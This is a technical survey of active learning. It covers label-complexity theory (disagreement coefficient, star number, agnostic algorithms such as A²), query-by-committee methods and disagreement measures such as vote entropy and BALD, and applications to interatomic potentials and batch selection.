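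If the interval covers one number in 1,000, finding the first "yes" takes about 1,000 labels on average. Binary search can then locate both ends to within a twentieth of the interval's width with only about ten more. A single "yes" reduces the disagreement coefficient from as much as 1/ε to at most 4, according to Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2016) in *Search Improves Label for Active Learning*.

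A better rule for choosing queries doesn't solve this problem. Beygelzimer and colleagues cite Dasgupta's 2005 result that any learner that can only ask for labels needs on the order of 1/ε of them to find an arbitrary interval with error at most ε. Intervals are a simple model of a rare class, such as hate speech among ordinary posts. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that finding the first example of such a class can exhaust a project's labeling budget.

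The learner may also be unable to detect that it has finished. If the correct rule labels everything "no", a learner that answers "no" by default is right about every item before it receives any labels, but it cannot confirm this. Even if one item in 1,000 were a "yes", a random sample of 3,000 items would have a 5% chance of containing only "no" items. Hanneke reports that finding an accurate rule and verifying it takes essentially as many labels in this case as passive learning does.

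Hanneke shows how a learner can do better if it doesn't have to verify its result. Suppose again that nothing is positive and the learner has already seen many "no" labels. It picks one disputed number, x, and considers both possible answers. If x were a "yes", the interval would have to fit in the small gap around x, so every number outside that gap would be a "no". The learner can accept this conclusion without a query because some hypotheses that label x "yes" have a tiny interval there and almost no error. Hanneke uses further splits of this kind to prove that any passive learner can be turned into an active one that needs a vanishing fraction of the passive learner's labels as the target error shrinks. This applies to every set of hypotheses with a finite VC dimension if the labels are error-free, except on problems that are already easy for the passive learner. The result describes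 the limit and gives no figure for a particular label budget.

Beygelzimer and colleagues instead have people search for examples as well as label them. Someone building a hate speech filter can find examples with a web search in minutes, while a random batch of text may contain none. In the paper's formal model, a person is given a set of hypotheses and looks for an item that all of them label wrongly. The algorithm starts with a single rule that labels everything negative, so any positive example is a counterexample. It then alternates between searches and CAL, and moves to a richer set of hypotheses whenever a search shows that the current one is too simple. If the correct rule consists of k separate intervals, the algorithm needs at most k + log₂(1/ε) searches to reach an error of ε, or about 15 for five intervals and an error of 0.1%. The number of labels grows only as a power of log(1/ε).

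Asking for a counterexample to the whole version space has an advantage over asking for a mistake by one classifier. If every surviving hypothesis gets an item wrong, the set of hypotheses is inadequate, whereas one classifier's mistake at the edge of an interval may reveal little about other items. CAL alone would never find such a counterexample, because it queries only where the hypotheses disagree. But the guarantee assumes that the search finds a counterexample whenever one exists, and an editor who gives up after an hour may have missed one.

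### Disputes with one dissenter

CAL queries any disputed item, even if almost all the remaining hypotheses agree on its label. When it queried 0.41 in the table, about 90% of the remaining cut-offs already gave the label 1, and the answer narrowed the gap only from 0.29 to 0.26. The disagreement coefficient doesn't reflect this imbalance either, because it measures how many items are in dispute but not how evenly the hypotheses split over them.

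Querying every disputed item takes only a few more labels on a line, where CAL needs about 14 to narrow the gap to 1/1,000 and a committee of two needs about 12. CAL also goes through only a third as many numbers as the committee to find each query.

The difference can be much larger when a few odd hypotheses keep many items in dispute. Suppose the line is divided into 1,000 short stretches, and the learner must consider both plain cut-offs and cut-offs with one exception, a stretch in which the labels are reversed. If the correct rule is a plain cut-off, CAL still has to request a label in nearly every stretch, roughly 1,000 in all, because a hypothesis with its exception in a given stretch can survive until a number there is labeled. Suppose instead that a committee of two uses a prior that gives all the exceptions together a probability of 1%, spread evenly over the stretches. Its members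 disagree about a number far from the gap only about one time in 50,000, so nearly all of its queries go toward finding the cut-off.

The committee needs fewer labels here only because of its prior. If the correct rule has an exception, the committee will probably stop without finding it and misclassify one item in 1,000. That may be acceptable for a spam filter but not for a system that screens for something rare and dangerous. CAL would have found the exception, but it would have needed nearly as many labels as random sampling.

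Dasgupta calls methods like CAL "mellow" and methods that look for the most informative queries "aggressive". One aggressive approach rates an item by the pairs of clearly different hypotheses that it separates, since either label eliminates at least one hypothesis in each pair. Dasgupta's "splitting index", which measures how common such items are, gives nearly tight limits on what any learner can achieve for a given set of hypotheses and distribution of items. Hanneke acknowledges that the disagreement coefficient sometimes gives larger bounds, but finds it easier to calculate and extend to noisy labels. *Active Learning with Connections to Confidence-rated Prediction* presents an aggressive method that also tolerates noise. It judges an item's uncertainty using classifiers that can abstain but guarantee a low error, and it needs fewer labels than disagreement-based methods.

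### The star number

The disagreement coefficient depends on the correct rule and the distribution of items, and a project doesn't fully know either in advance. In *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, Hanneke and Yang (2014) instead study how many labels the best possible learner needs in the worst case over all correct rules and all distributions. They find that, when there is little noise, this number depends mainly on what they call the star number.

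The star number is the largest s for which some set of s items and some central hypothesis meet this condition: for each item, another hypothesis disagrees with the central one on that item alone. The 1,000 rival rules above form a star with 1,000 points. For cut-offs the star number is only 2, because moving the cut-off past a second item on the same side also changes the label of the first. For intervals it is infinite, because a tiny interval can pick out any one of arbitrarily many numbers. It is also infinite for straight lines in a plane, because any number of items can be placed along a curve so that a line can cut off each one separately.

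A large star makes a problem hard because all the items might come from it. If those items are equally common and the central hypothesis labels them all "no", the learner has to check them more or less one by one for an exception. This takes on the order of s labels, or 1/ε if that is smaller, because a mistake on a single item rarer than ε doesn't matter.

Hanneke and Yang prove that almost every measure of difficulty in the earlier literature, including the disagreement coefficient and the splitting index, has a worst-case value exactly equal to the star number. In the worst case, then, an aggressive method can improve little on CAL. Like intervals, most of the interesting sets of hypotheses have a worst case essentially no better than passive learning. These include linear classifiers, even though their disagreement coefficient is only of order √d when the data are uniform on a sphere.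 Guaranteeing large savings for linear classifiers therefore requires assumptions about the data.

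## What noisy labels do to the guarantees

CAL and the original committee algorithm permanently discard a hypothesis after one conflicting label, which is safe only if every label is right and some hypothesis is perfect. In the agnostic setting, neither has to be true. The best hypothesis has an error of ν, which may be well above zero, and the learner looks for one with an error of at most ν + ε. The error ν can come from labelers' mistakes, items with no clear answer, or a set of hypotheses too simple for the task.

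If the best cut-off on a line conflicts with 5% of the labels, scattered evenly, each query has a 5% chance of eliminating it. Without noise, CAL needs about 14 queries to narrow the gap to 1/1,000. With this noise, the best cut-off has a 49% chance of surviving 14 queries and a 5% chance of surviving 60. Two items at the same position with different labels would eliminate every hypothesis.

Choosing queries also raises the share of noisy labels the learner receives. In *Agnostic Active Learning*, Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006) call most active learning strategies "noise seeking", because the most informative items tend to lie near the boundary between the classes, where labels are least reliable. If 2% of all labels conflict with the best hypothesis, and all of them are in a disputed region that has shrunk to 4% of the items, then half the labels the learner requests there conflict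 with that hypothesis.

### Discarding only what is clearly worse

The algorithm that Balcan and colleagues propose, A² (for "agnostic active"), queries only disputed items, as CAL does, but needs more evidence before it eliminates a hypothesis. It works in rounds:

1. Draw random items from the region of disagreement of the remaining hypotheses and query them.
2. Compute a lower and an upper bound on each hypothesis's error rate in that region, wide enough to hold for all hypotheses at once with high probability.
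3. Discard every hypothesis whose lower bound is above the lowest upper bound.
4. If the region has shrunk by half, start a new round with fresh labels from the smaller region. If not, add more labels and return to step 2.

Suppose the hypothesis with the lowest upper bound has an error between 8% and 16%. A² discards a hypothesis whose error is between 18% and 30%, but keeps one whose error is between 14% and 24%, because it might still be better. As long as the bounds hold, A² can't discard the best hypothesis, because its lower bound is at most its true error, which is no higher than any other hypothesis's true error and so no higher than any other upper bound.

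A² can ignore the items outside the region of disagreement because the remaining hypotheses all label them the same way. Those labels may be wrong, but every remaining hypothesis makes the same mistakes, so the mistakes don't affect which hypothesis is best. A² can therefore find a nearly best hypothesis without estimating its total error.

Labeling only items in the region of disagreement also saves labels. If the region contains 10% of items, the learner can compare hypotheses to within one percentage point overall by measuring their error rates in the region to within ten points. The number of labels needed to estimate a rate is inversely proportional to the square of the tolerated error, so this takes about a hundredth as many labels as measuring to within one point. A² stops when the region's probability multiplied by the remaining uncertainty is at most ε.

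Balcan and colleagues prove that A² never needs many more labels than a passive learner that relies on the same kind of bounds, which needs about d/ε² labels up to logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension. For cut-offs on a line, A² keeps the exponential savings if ν is below ε/16, but needs on the order of ν²/ε² labels if ν is above ε.

The condition for exponential savings is very strict. With ε at 1%, the best cut-off must conflict with fewer than one label in 1,600. For linear classifiers with items spread uniformly over a sphere, the paper's condition is ν < ε/(16√d), which in 100 dimensions means fewer than one label in 16,000. The condition is this strict because errors can concentrate in the shrinking region. When the region has probability Δ, the best hypothesis's error rate inside it can be as high as ν/Δ. If ν is below ε/16, this rate stays below 1/16 until the region's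 probability has shrunk to ε. If ν is larger than ε, the labels can become little better than coin flips while the region's probability is still above ε.

Hanneke's 2007 analysis extended these results from particular examples to any set of hypotheses by bounding A²'s label complexity in terms of the disagreement coefficient θ. Later algorithms improved the bound, as Wiener and colleagues recount. Up to logarithmic factors, it is now

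θ · d · (ν²/ε² + 1).

When ν is zero, this is CAL's bound. The formula uses θ only for radii above ν + ε, so θ is at most 1/(ν + ε) here.

One of those later algorithms is also simpler to run. A² has to maintain bounds for every hypothesis, which is impractical for a large set. *A general agnostic active learning algorithm* (Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni, 2007) replaces this step with ordinary supervised training. As in the noise-free version of CAL, the learner trains once for each possible label of a new item, but it now compares the numbers of mistakes. Suppose the best classifier that labels the item "yes" makes 62 mistakes on the labels so far and the best one that labels it "no" makes 31. If chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large, the learner accepts "no" without a query. Otherwise it requests a label. The algorithm never needs more labels than the usual bound for supervised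 learning.

### Weighting labels by their chance of a query

A² queries every item it draws from the disputed region. A learner can instead query some kinds of items more often than others, but then its labels no longer represent the stream. Importance weighting corrects for this. The learner queries each item with a known probability p and counts each label it receives 1/p times. Each item thus counts 1/p times with probability p and zero times otherwise, which averages out to once.

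In a stream of 1,000 items, for example, a learner might query each of 800 items with a probability of 10% and always query the other 200. Hypothesis A is wrong about 40 of the 800 and 60 of the 200. Hypothesis B is wrong about 120 of the 800 and 10 of the 200.

| | Queried 10% of the time | Always queried | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Labels bought, on average | 80 | 200 | 280 |
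| A's mistakes among the labels | 4 | 60 | 64 |
| B's mistakes among the labels | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| A's mistakes after weighting | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| B's mistakes after weighting | 120 | 10 | 130 |

Without weights, A seems to have an error rate of 23% and B 8%, so the learner would choose B. The weighted estimates equal the true error rates, 10% for A and 13% for B, so A is better.

The estimates are right on average, but they vary more when the labeling probability p is small. A's 40 mistakes of the first kind yield four labeled mistakes on average, and two more or fewer would change the estimate by two points. Lowering p from 10% to 1% would save 72 labels but raise the standard error of A's estimate from 1.9 points to 6.3. If p is zero, weighting can't correct the estimate, because the learner never sees a label. CAL and A² can set p to zero outside the disputed region only because the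 hypotheses they compare agree there.

### How much noise cancels the savings

No choice of queries can remove the ν²/ε² term. Balcan and colleagues cite Kääriäinen's proof that every active learner needs at least on the order of ν²/ε² labels in the worst case. For a set of hypotheses with VC dimension d, the lower bound is of order dν²/ε².

A simple case shows where this bound comes from. Suppose a stream contains easy items, whose labels the learner already knows, and ten equally common kinds of hard items. Within each hard kind, one of the two labels is slightly more common, and the learner has to find out which. Its hypotheses cover every combination of answers, so d is 10. If hard items make up 20% of the stream and the more common label appears 55% of the time, even the best hypothesis has an error rate of 9% over the whole stream. A learner that picks the wrong label for half of the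 hard kinds has an error rate one percentage point higher.

Finding the more common label with 95% confidence takes about 270 labels for each kind, or 2,700 in all. An active learner can query only hard items, while a passive learner finds a hard item only one time in five and so needs about 13,400 labels. The table varies the share of hard items and adjusts the labels so that choosing the wrong label for half the kinds always loses one point.

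| Hard items in the stream | More common label | Best possible error ν | Labels, active | Labels, passive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 4% | 650 | 6,500 |
| 20% | 55% | 9% | 2,700 | 13,400 |
| 50% | 52% | 24% | 16,900 | 33,800 |
| 80% | 51.25% | 39% | 43,300 | 54,100 |

The active learner saves 90% of the labels in the first row but only 20% in the last. Its percentage savings also no longer grow as the target gets stricter, because halving the tolerated extra error roughly quadruples the number of labels each learner needs.

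In this example, the active learner is given the location of the hard items. The general upper bound has an extra factor θ, which can cancel the remaining savings. When ν is well above ε, passive learning takes on the order of dν/ε² labels. If ν is 10% and θ is 10, the bound for disagreement-based methods, θdν²/ε², is just as large.

Noise does much less damage when it is spread evenly. If labelers err at random on 10% of items everywhere on the cut-off line, the learner can query nine neighboring numbers at each step of a binary search and take the majority answer, which is right about 99.9% of the time. Ten steps take 90 labels instead of 10, but the reduction in labels is still exponential. The hard items above need so many queries because their labels are close to fifty-fifty.

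Many real problems probably lie between these two cases, with labels that become less reliable toward the boundary. The Tsybakov noise condition describes such problems. It requires the best possible rule to be in the set. It also requires the share of items whose probability of a "yes" is within t of one half to be at most proportional to t^(α/(1−α)). The parameter α lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means fewer items with a probability near one half. If the probability of a "yes" rises steadily through one half at the cut-off, α is 1/2.

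Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, prove that a passive learner then needs on the order of d/ε^(2−α) labels, which removes a logarithmic factor that had separated the upper and lower bounds for twenty years. *Improved Algorithms for Agnostic Pool-based Active Classification* (2021) gives the corresponding bound for disagreement-based methods as θd/ε^(2−2α), up to logarithmic factors. On the cut-off line with α at 1/2, the passive learner needs labels in proportion to 1/ε^1.5 and the active learner in proportion to 1/ε. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the active learner needs a tenth as many labels as the passive one at an ε of 1% and a hundredth as many at 0.01%, so its advantage keeps growing but is far from exponential.

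### Querying only part of the disputed region

Like CAL, A² and its successors may query any item on which hypotheses disagree, even if only a few differ from the rest. This is why the factor θ enters the bounds. Several later methods query more selectively.

The algorithm in Zhang and Chaudhuri's *Beyond Disagreement-based Agnostic Active Learning* (2014) uses a classifier that can abstain, and queries only where it abstains. Elsewhere the classifier's error must stay below a set limit, whichever remaining hypothesis is right. With the 1,000 rival rules that each label a single item "yes", CAL would query every item. But a classifier that always answers "no" is wrong about at most one item in 1,000, so with an allowed error of 0.1% it never has to abstain, and the learner needs no labels. In the agnostic setting ν is unknown, so the algorithm can't calculate in advance how many labels each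 round will take. Instead, it keeps doubling the number of labels until its estimates are precise enough.

In *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015), Huang and colleagues instead vary the probability of a query within the disputed region, querying an item less often if its label would reveal little about the best hypothesis. Their bound on the number of labels still contains θ. In a long stream of n items, its leading term allows up to about 4θνn labels, or 8% of the stream if θ is 2 and ν is 1%. They point out that the proof uses only the fact that the algorithm never queries outside the region, so the bound does not reflect the labels saved inside it.

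The method in *Improved Algorithms for Agnostic Pool-based Active Classification* has a better guarantee than disagreement-based methods. Its label complexity exceeds theirs by at most logarithmic factors, and for some problems it is far lower.

For a finite set of hypotheses H, a learner can also compete with the best possible algorithm for that set and distribution of items. If some algorithm can reach an error of order ν with m queries, an algorithm that splits the hypotheses can do so with on the order of m·log|H| queries. With 1,000 hypotheses, the base-two logarithm is about 10. Improving on this factor is NP-hard in general, so probably no fast algorithm can do it. The guarantee is weaker than A²'s in one respect, because an error of order ν may be several times ν, which could be a serious loss if the best hypothesis is wrong 5% of the time.

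### A saving for every set of hypotheses

None of these results settled whether active learning helps with every set of hypotheses when the noise is arbitrary. As late as May 2025, *Active Learning via Regression Beyond Realizability* (2025) summarized earlier work as showing that active learning can't, in general, do significantly better than passive learning in this setting.

*Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) settled the question with an algorithm whose leading term is smaller than that of passive learning by a factor proportional to ν, for every set of hypotheses with a finite VC dimension. The leading term no longer contains θ, and it falls from order dν/ε² for passive learning to order dν²/ε², which matches the lower bound. With d = 10, ε = 1% and ν = 5%, and ignoring constants, that is 250 labels instead of 5,000. The earlier summary and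 the new theorem are compatible, because the saving is modest when ν is 30% and large when it is 1%.

Hanneke and colleagues describe the strategy as isolating regions of high variance, where labels are least informative about which hypothesis is better, while gradually discarding hypotheses. They use a similar strategy in their passive learner, which searches for pairs of hypotheses that have nearly the lowest error but disagree about many items. It sets aside the items on which such a pair disagrees, then looks for another such pair on the remaining items.

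The learner can set aside only a small share of the stream in this way. When two hypotheses disagree about an item, one of them must be wrong, so at least one of the pair is wrong on at least half of the items they dispute. Removing those items lowers that hypothesis's error on the rest by at least half their share of the stream. Because the hypothesis was already close to the best, the lowest achievable error on the remaining items falls by nearly as much. That error starts at ν and can't fall below zero, so the share set aside can reach only a small multiple of ν before the learner runs out of such pairs.

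An active learner can then concentrate its labels on this small set of items, while a passive learner comes across them only in proportion to ν. Outside the set, hypotheses with nearly equal errors also give nearly the same answers, so telling good ones from bad takes far fewer labels. A² includes every item on which any remaining hypotheses disagree, which can be up to about θν of the stream. The newer strategy sets an item aside only if two nearly optimal hypotheses disagree on it and on many others.

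The lower-order terms still matter, especially when there is little noise. The leading term, dν²/ε², vanishes when ν is zero, but learning intervals or linear classifiers, whose star number is infinite, still takes on the order of 1/ε labels in the worst case. Again leaving out constants, the leading term is larger than 1/ε only if ε is below dν², which is 0.1% when d is 10 and ν is 1%. With a looser target, the lower-order terms may determine how many labels a project needs, and in the worst case the saving over passive learning can be small.

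Hanneke's theorem also bounds the number of labels but not the computing time. The related passive learner must find the hypotheses with the fewest mistakes and search for pairs that differ widely. Checking every hypothesis works for a few thousand, but for linear classifiers in many dimensions, even finding the one with the fewest mistakes on noisy labels is NP-hard, so a direct implementation is impractical for most models used in practice. *Active Learning via Regression Beyond Realizability* raises the same objection to earlier theory and replaces the search for the fewest mistakes with regression, which standard gradient methods can handle. But its guarantee requires the best available regression model to stay sufficiently on the right side of the decision boundary, a condition that arbitrary noise can violate.

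## Building a committee and measuring its disagreement

The original committee algorithm draws its members from the version space, but many practical models don't have one. A model that outputs probabilities gives almost every label some chance, so a surprising label makes the model less plausible without ruling it out. *Committee-Based Sample Selection For Probabilistic Classifiers* (Argamon-Engelson and Dagan, 1999) replaced the version space with the posterior, which gives every possible model a probability given the labels so far.

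They tested this on part-of-speech tagging, in which a program marks each word in a text as a noun, a verb or another class. "Hand", for example, can be a noun or a verb depending on the words around it. Their tagger used counts from the labeled text to estimate how likely a word is to have a certain tag and how likely one tag is to follow another. To create a committee member, the learner shifted each estimate at random. If a word appeared N times in the labeled text and a share μ of those appearances were nouns, the shift had a variance of μ(1−μ)/N. For a word that has appeared four times, three of them as a noun, the members' estimates scatter around 75% with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. After 400 appearances with the same share of nouns, the standard deviation is only 2 points, so the members differ most where the labeled text provides the least evidence.

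In the simplest version, the learner draws two committee members for each short stretch of text and requests labels if they tag it differently. Other versions draw five members and score their disagreement. A tagger that learned from all the text in order needed 98,000 labeled ambiguous words to get 92.6% of ambiguous words right. The committee methods needed 18,000 to 25,000, about a fifth to a quarter as many. The two-member version did about as well as the others and had no settings to tune. The labels came from a corpus that people had already tagged, so the experiment didn't measure annotators' time, and the words a committee selects may take longer than average to tag.

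### Votes, probabilities and numbers

Argamon-Engelson and Dagan scored disagreement by vote entropy. If V(y) of the k members choose label y for an item, its vote entropy is

VE = −Σ_y [V(y)/k] log [V(y)/k].

Vote entropy is zero when all members agree and highest when the votes split evenly. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan divided it by its largest possible value and found that it averaged 0.25 on words their part-of-speech tagger got right and 0.66 on words it got wrong.

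Vote entropy ignores how confident the members are. McCallum and Nigam (1998), in *Employing EM and Pool-Based Active Learning for Text Classification*, instead used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Let p_m(y) be the probability that member m gives to label y, and p̄(y) the average over all members. The members' average divergence from the committee mean is

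KL = (1/k) Σ_m Σ_y p_m(y) log [p_m(y) / p̄(y)].

A third measure is the mutual information between the label and the model, which is another name for the expected information gain. Houlsby and colleagues named the method that selects items this way BALD, for "Bayesian active learning by disagreement". With H for entropy, a committee estimates the score as

MI = H(p̄) − (1/k) Σ_m H(p_m).

The score is high when the average is uncertain but the members are confident. Steck and Jaakkola (2002) explain in *Unsupervised Active Learning in Large Domains* that the average divergence from the mean equals the information gain, so the last two formulas give the same number for a committee with equal weights.

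When the models predict a number f_m instead of a class, the usual score is the variance of their predictions,

Var = (1/k) Σ_m (f_m − f̄)².

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Active Learning with Selective Time-Step Acquisition for PDEs* that the variance of the committee's predictions is half the expected squared difference between two members drawn at random. If votes are coded as 1 and 0, and F is the fraction of members voting 1, the variance is F(1−F), which is half the probability that two students disagree in the original algorithm.

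To see how the measures differ, suppose three members give these probabilities of a "yes" for two items.

| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of "yes" | 95%, 95%, 5% | 55%, 55%, 45% |
| Votes | yes, yes, no | yes, yes, no |
| Entropy of the average prediction | 0.93 bits | 1.00 bits |
| Vote entropy | 0.92 bits | 0.92 bits |
| KL from the mean, or mutual information | 0.65 bits | 0.006 bits |
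| Variance of the probabilities | 0.18 | 0.002 |

The entropy of the average prediction, which doesn't account for disagreement, is slightly higher for item B. Vote entropy is the same for both items. Mutual information is about 100 times higher for item A, where confident members contradict each other, than for item B, where all three are unsure.

Argamon-Engelson and Dagan defend votes with an example in which a learner must predict heads or tails for coins of different colors. Four committee members estimate a red coin's chance of heads at 55%, 55%, 60% and 60%, and a blue coin's at 45%, 45%, 55% and 55%. All four predict heads for red, so vote entropy is zero, and more red flips are unlikely to change the prediction. The members split evenly on blue, so its vote entropy is at the maximum. The split is a good reason to prefer blue to red, but not to give blue the highest possible score.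 One blue flip yields only 0.007 bits of mutual information, and a learner that makes the wrong prediction for blue is wrong 55% of the time instead of 45%. The choice of measure matters less when most items have a clear answer, as words in a sentence usually do. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan doubted that the KL measure was any better than vote entropy for their purposes.

Vote entropy can also leave thousands of items tied for first place when the learner ranks a large pool, because with three members and a yes-or-no label it takes only two values, 0 and 0.92 bits. Using the members' predicted probabilities instead of their votes breaks the ties. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) notes that duplicate members also cause problems in committees of decision trees, because each copy of the same tree counts as a separate vote.

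The mutual information measured with a committee of k members can't exceed log₂ k bits. This limit rarely matters for a yes-or-no label, but Steck and Jaakkola studied experiments that switch off a gene and record how many others respond. If ten independent yes-or-no questions about the gene network are open, a committee needs at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 members to represent every combination of answers. Steck and Jaakkola therefore averaged the KL divergence between pairs of members, which can work with a committee of two. This average doesn't equal the information gain, but it grows in proportion to the number of open questions.

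Mutual information also measures how much a label reveals about the model, and that information isn't always useful for prediction. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) criticizes BALD for ignoring which inputs the model will have to handle. The same weakness appeared when a learner used all its queries on one of two high-low games.

### Choosing which quantum calculations to run

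In chemistry, committees predict numbers, and the oracle is a computer program. An interatomic potential is a model that predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces on them. Its training labels often come from density functional theory (DFT), a slow quantum-mechanical calculation. The same arrangement and settings give practically the same answer each time, so there is practically no random noise in the labels to mistake for gaps in the models' knowledge. But DFT is an approximation, and more DFT labels can't correct its systematic errors.

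Smith, Nebgen and colleagues (2018), in *Less is more*, used five neural networks, each trained on a different split of the data, to build a potential for organic molecules. They divided the standard deviation of the five energy predictions by the square root of the number of atoms, because they assumed the atoms' errors are random and partly cancel. If the result exceeded 0.23 kilocalories per mole, they ran a DFT calculation. The standard deviation therefore had to exceed 0.92 for a molecule with 16 atoms and 1.84 for one with 64. They chose this threshold to catch 98% of the large errors on a test set, which meant flagging 58% of the molecules. The typical error was 7.4 kilocalories per mole on the flagged molecules and 1.5 on the rest.

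The committee also helped generate new items. In one procedure, Smith and colleagues used the networks to simulate a molecule's motion while slowly heating it from 300 to 1,000 kelvin. When the networks' predictions differed by more than the threshold, they stopped the simulation and calculated the energy of the arrangement it had reached. A DFT program can label strange arrangements of atoms, whereas people often couldn't read the characters that Baum and Lang generated.

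The resulting potential needed about 10% as much training data to match an earlier one. The final version used 5.5 million arrangements, a quarter of the earlier model's 22 million, and was about five times as accurate on a broad set of tests. The earlier data came from exhaustive sampling of small molecules, so the comparison doesn't show how well random choice from the committee's own candidates would have worked. Smith and colleagues also started with part of the earlier data set and used its existing labels to remove redundant arrangements, so the 10% refers to the size of the training set, not the total number of calculations run.

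*Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin, 2026) reviews more than seventy studies and reports that active learning often reduces the number of calculations tenfold for a potential that covers one material or molecule. In *Committee neural network potentials control generalization errors and enable active learning* (2020), one committee model needed only 814 calculations to describe liquid water, several kinds of ice and the surface between water and air.

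### How to make members that differ

A committee is useful only if its members disagree where the evidence supports more than one answer. Some common ways of creating this disagreement take far more resources than others.

| Committee | Cost | Variation it captures | Variation it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior sampling | Low for simple models, high for large networks | Parameter values that fit the labels | Models outside the assumed family |
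| Bagging: each member learns from a random resample of the labels | One training run per member | Dependence on particular labels | Patterns that no label shows |
| Boosting: each new member concentrates on earlier members' mistakes | One run per member, in sequence | Different treatments of hard items | Equally plausible models, since members have different roles |
| Dropout: copies of one network with random parts switched off | One full run, plus small adjustments | Dependence on particular parts of the network | Features the network never learned |
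| Networks with different random starting values | One full run per member | Different solutions that training can reach | Plausible answers that training avoids |
| Several output heads on one frozen network | One shared network, plus cheap heads | Different uses of the same internal features | Errors in those features |
| Models from different developers | No new training, but every model has to process every item | Differences in design, data and training | Errors from sources they share |

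Exact posterior sampling is closest to the original theory, and it was easy for the tagger because its parameters came from counts. For networks with millions of parameters, people usually use the other methods. Bagging draws as many items as there are labels, but with replacement, so each member gets about 63% of the distinct items, or about 32 out of 50. With so few labels, the members may differ because each has too little data. As the data set grows, the resamples produce increasingly similar models. *Active Learning for Optimal Experimental Design in Machine Learning-Based Building Energy System* (2026) warns that the quality of the uncertainty estimate depends on diversity among the members, while the computation required rises in proportion to their number.

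Dropout avoids most of the computation needed to train a committee. Ducoffe and Precioso (2015), in *QBDC*, trained one network to recognize handwritten digits and made three thinned copies by removing half of its units at random. Because a copy might no longer fit the labeled data, they retrained its last layer. They then requested labels for the images on which the most copies disagreed with the majority. With less than 30% of the training labels, the average error was 1.10%, compared with 2.13% for the same number of randomly chosen images. But all three copies inherited their features from the same network, so their disagreement couldn't reveal a feature that the network had failed to learn.

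Separate training runs allow larger differences but don't guarantee them. Young's eight networks started from different random values and still converged on the same uninformative prediction. The extra computation also becomes hard to justify for large pretrained models. *Multi-head committees enable direct uncertainty prediction for atomistic foundation models* (Beck, Simko and colleagues, 2025) describes a committee of eight small output heads on a single frozen network already trained on 146,000 crystal structures. The heads added less than 0.2% to the number of parameters and took 37 hours to train on one graphics processor, compared with 2,600 processor-hours for the original network.

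In tests on smaller models, Beck and colleagues found that disagreement among heads indicated errors in the predicted forces almost as well as disagreement among eight independent networks. Both kinds of committee were much worse at indicating errors in energy, with a correlation of 0.37 for each on a set of ten molecules. On the large frozen network, the heads occasionally agreed closely on a force that was badly wrong. Beck and colleagues think this happened when a structure resembled some of the training data, which led all the heads to similar predictions. *BALD-SAM* (2026) takes the same shortcut in image segmentation. It freezes a network with hundreds of millions of parameters and calculates mutual information only over the last layer of a small added head.

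Models of different types don't share a frozen network. *Diversity-Aware Active Learning Builds Materials Datasets for Current and Future Objectives* (2026) uses a random forest and a set of boosted trees, which combine decision trees in different ways, and scores each material by the absolute difference between their predictions. Models from different developers also differ in training data and methods. But such models aren't draws from a posterior, so a formula for mutual information no longer measures what a label would reveal about the right model. One poor member can also cause most of the disagreements. Ding, Martín-Guerrero and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning in Physics*, warn that if a committee's predictions are close to random, the method performs like random sampling or worse. And if the team can't retrain the models, the models will keep disagreeing about the same kinds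 of items even after people have labeled many of them.

### How many members are enough

If a fraction F of the plausible models label an item "yes", the chance that k independently drawn members all agree, and so miss the dispute, is F^k + (1−F)^k. When the models split evenly, three members miss it 25% of the time and eight members less than 1%. When only one model in ten labels the item differently, three members miss the dispute 73% of the time and eight miss it 43% of the time. Extra members therefore help most with minority views. Two members were enough for the tagger because it drew a new pair for each stretch of text, so a dispute that one pair missed could show up later in a similar passage. A learner that ranks a whole pool with one fixed committee can't catch a dispute it missed until it retrains.

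Chepkasov and colleagues report that committees for interatomic potentials typically have three to eight members, and that disagreement has correlated only weakly and unreliably with the true error in several recent comparisons. Bi, Wang and Cheng (2026) show in *Full-data accuracy with fewer labels* that a weak correlation can still be enough to choose useful training items. They started with a model of liquid water and used several methods to choose among 1,140 arrangements of ice. The committee had four members at first and three later. The table gives the average energy errors in thousandths of an electronvolt per atom.

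| Method | After 50 labels | After 100 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Committee disagreement | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Uncertainty from one network's last layer | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Random choice | 11.9 | not given here |

A model trained on all the available data had an error of 1.3. The committee did best with very few labels, but by 100 labels the single network was ahead, and it didn't need the extra training runs. The single-network method measures how unfamiliar an item is by comparing its internal features with those of the training data, so it doesn't need a second prediction.

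### Near-duplicates at the top of the ranking

*BatchBALD* (2019) notes that the BALD criterion was meant for choosing one item and retraining immediately. Retraining a large network for every label is too slow, so people usually take the top b items at once. These items may be redundant, because each member makes similar predictions for similar items, which therefore get similar scores. If a blurred video frame of a fox has the highest score in a pool, the next-highest scores may belong to other frames from the same video. Labeling one frame might resolve the committee's disagreement about the others, but the learner calculated their scores before it had that label.

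Suppose four models are equally plausible. Photographs 1 and 2 are near-copies, and for both, the first two models give "fox" a probability of 100% and the other two give it 0%. For photograph 3, the first and third models give "fox" 95%, and the second and fourth give it 5%. Photographs 1 and 2 each score 1 bit and photograph 3 scores 0.71 bits, so a learner that takes the top two selects the near-copies. Their labels together provide only 1 bit, because the second repeats the first. Labels for photographs 1 and 3 would have provided 1.71 bits.

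BatchBALD corrects for this by scoring the batch as a whole. *ConBatch-BAL* (2025) describes its score as the mutual information between all the labels and the model, which for a committee is

MI(batch) = H(y₁, …, y_b) − (1/k) Σ_m H_m(y₁, …, y_b).

The first term is the joint entropy of the labels under the whole committee, and the second is their average joint entropy under a single member. A second copy of an item adds almost nothing to either. Scoring every possible batch is infeasible, since there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten items from 1,000. In practice, the batch can be built one item at a time, with the scores updated after each choice.

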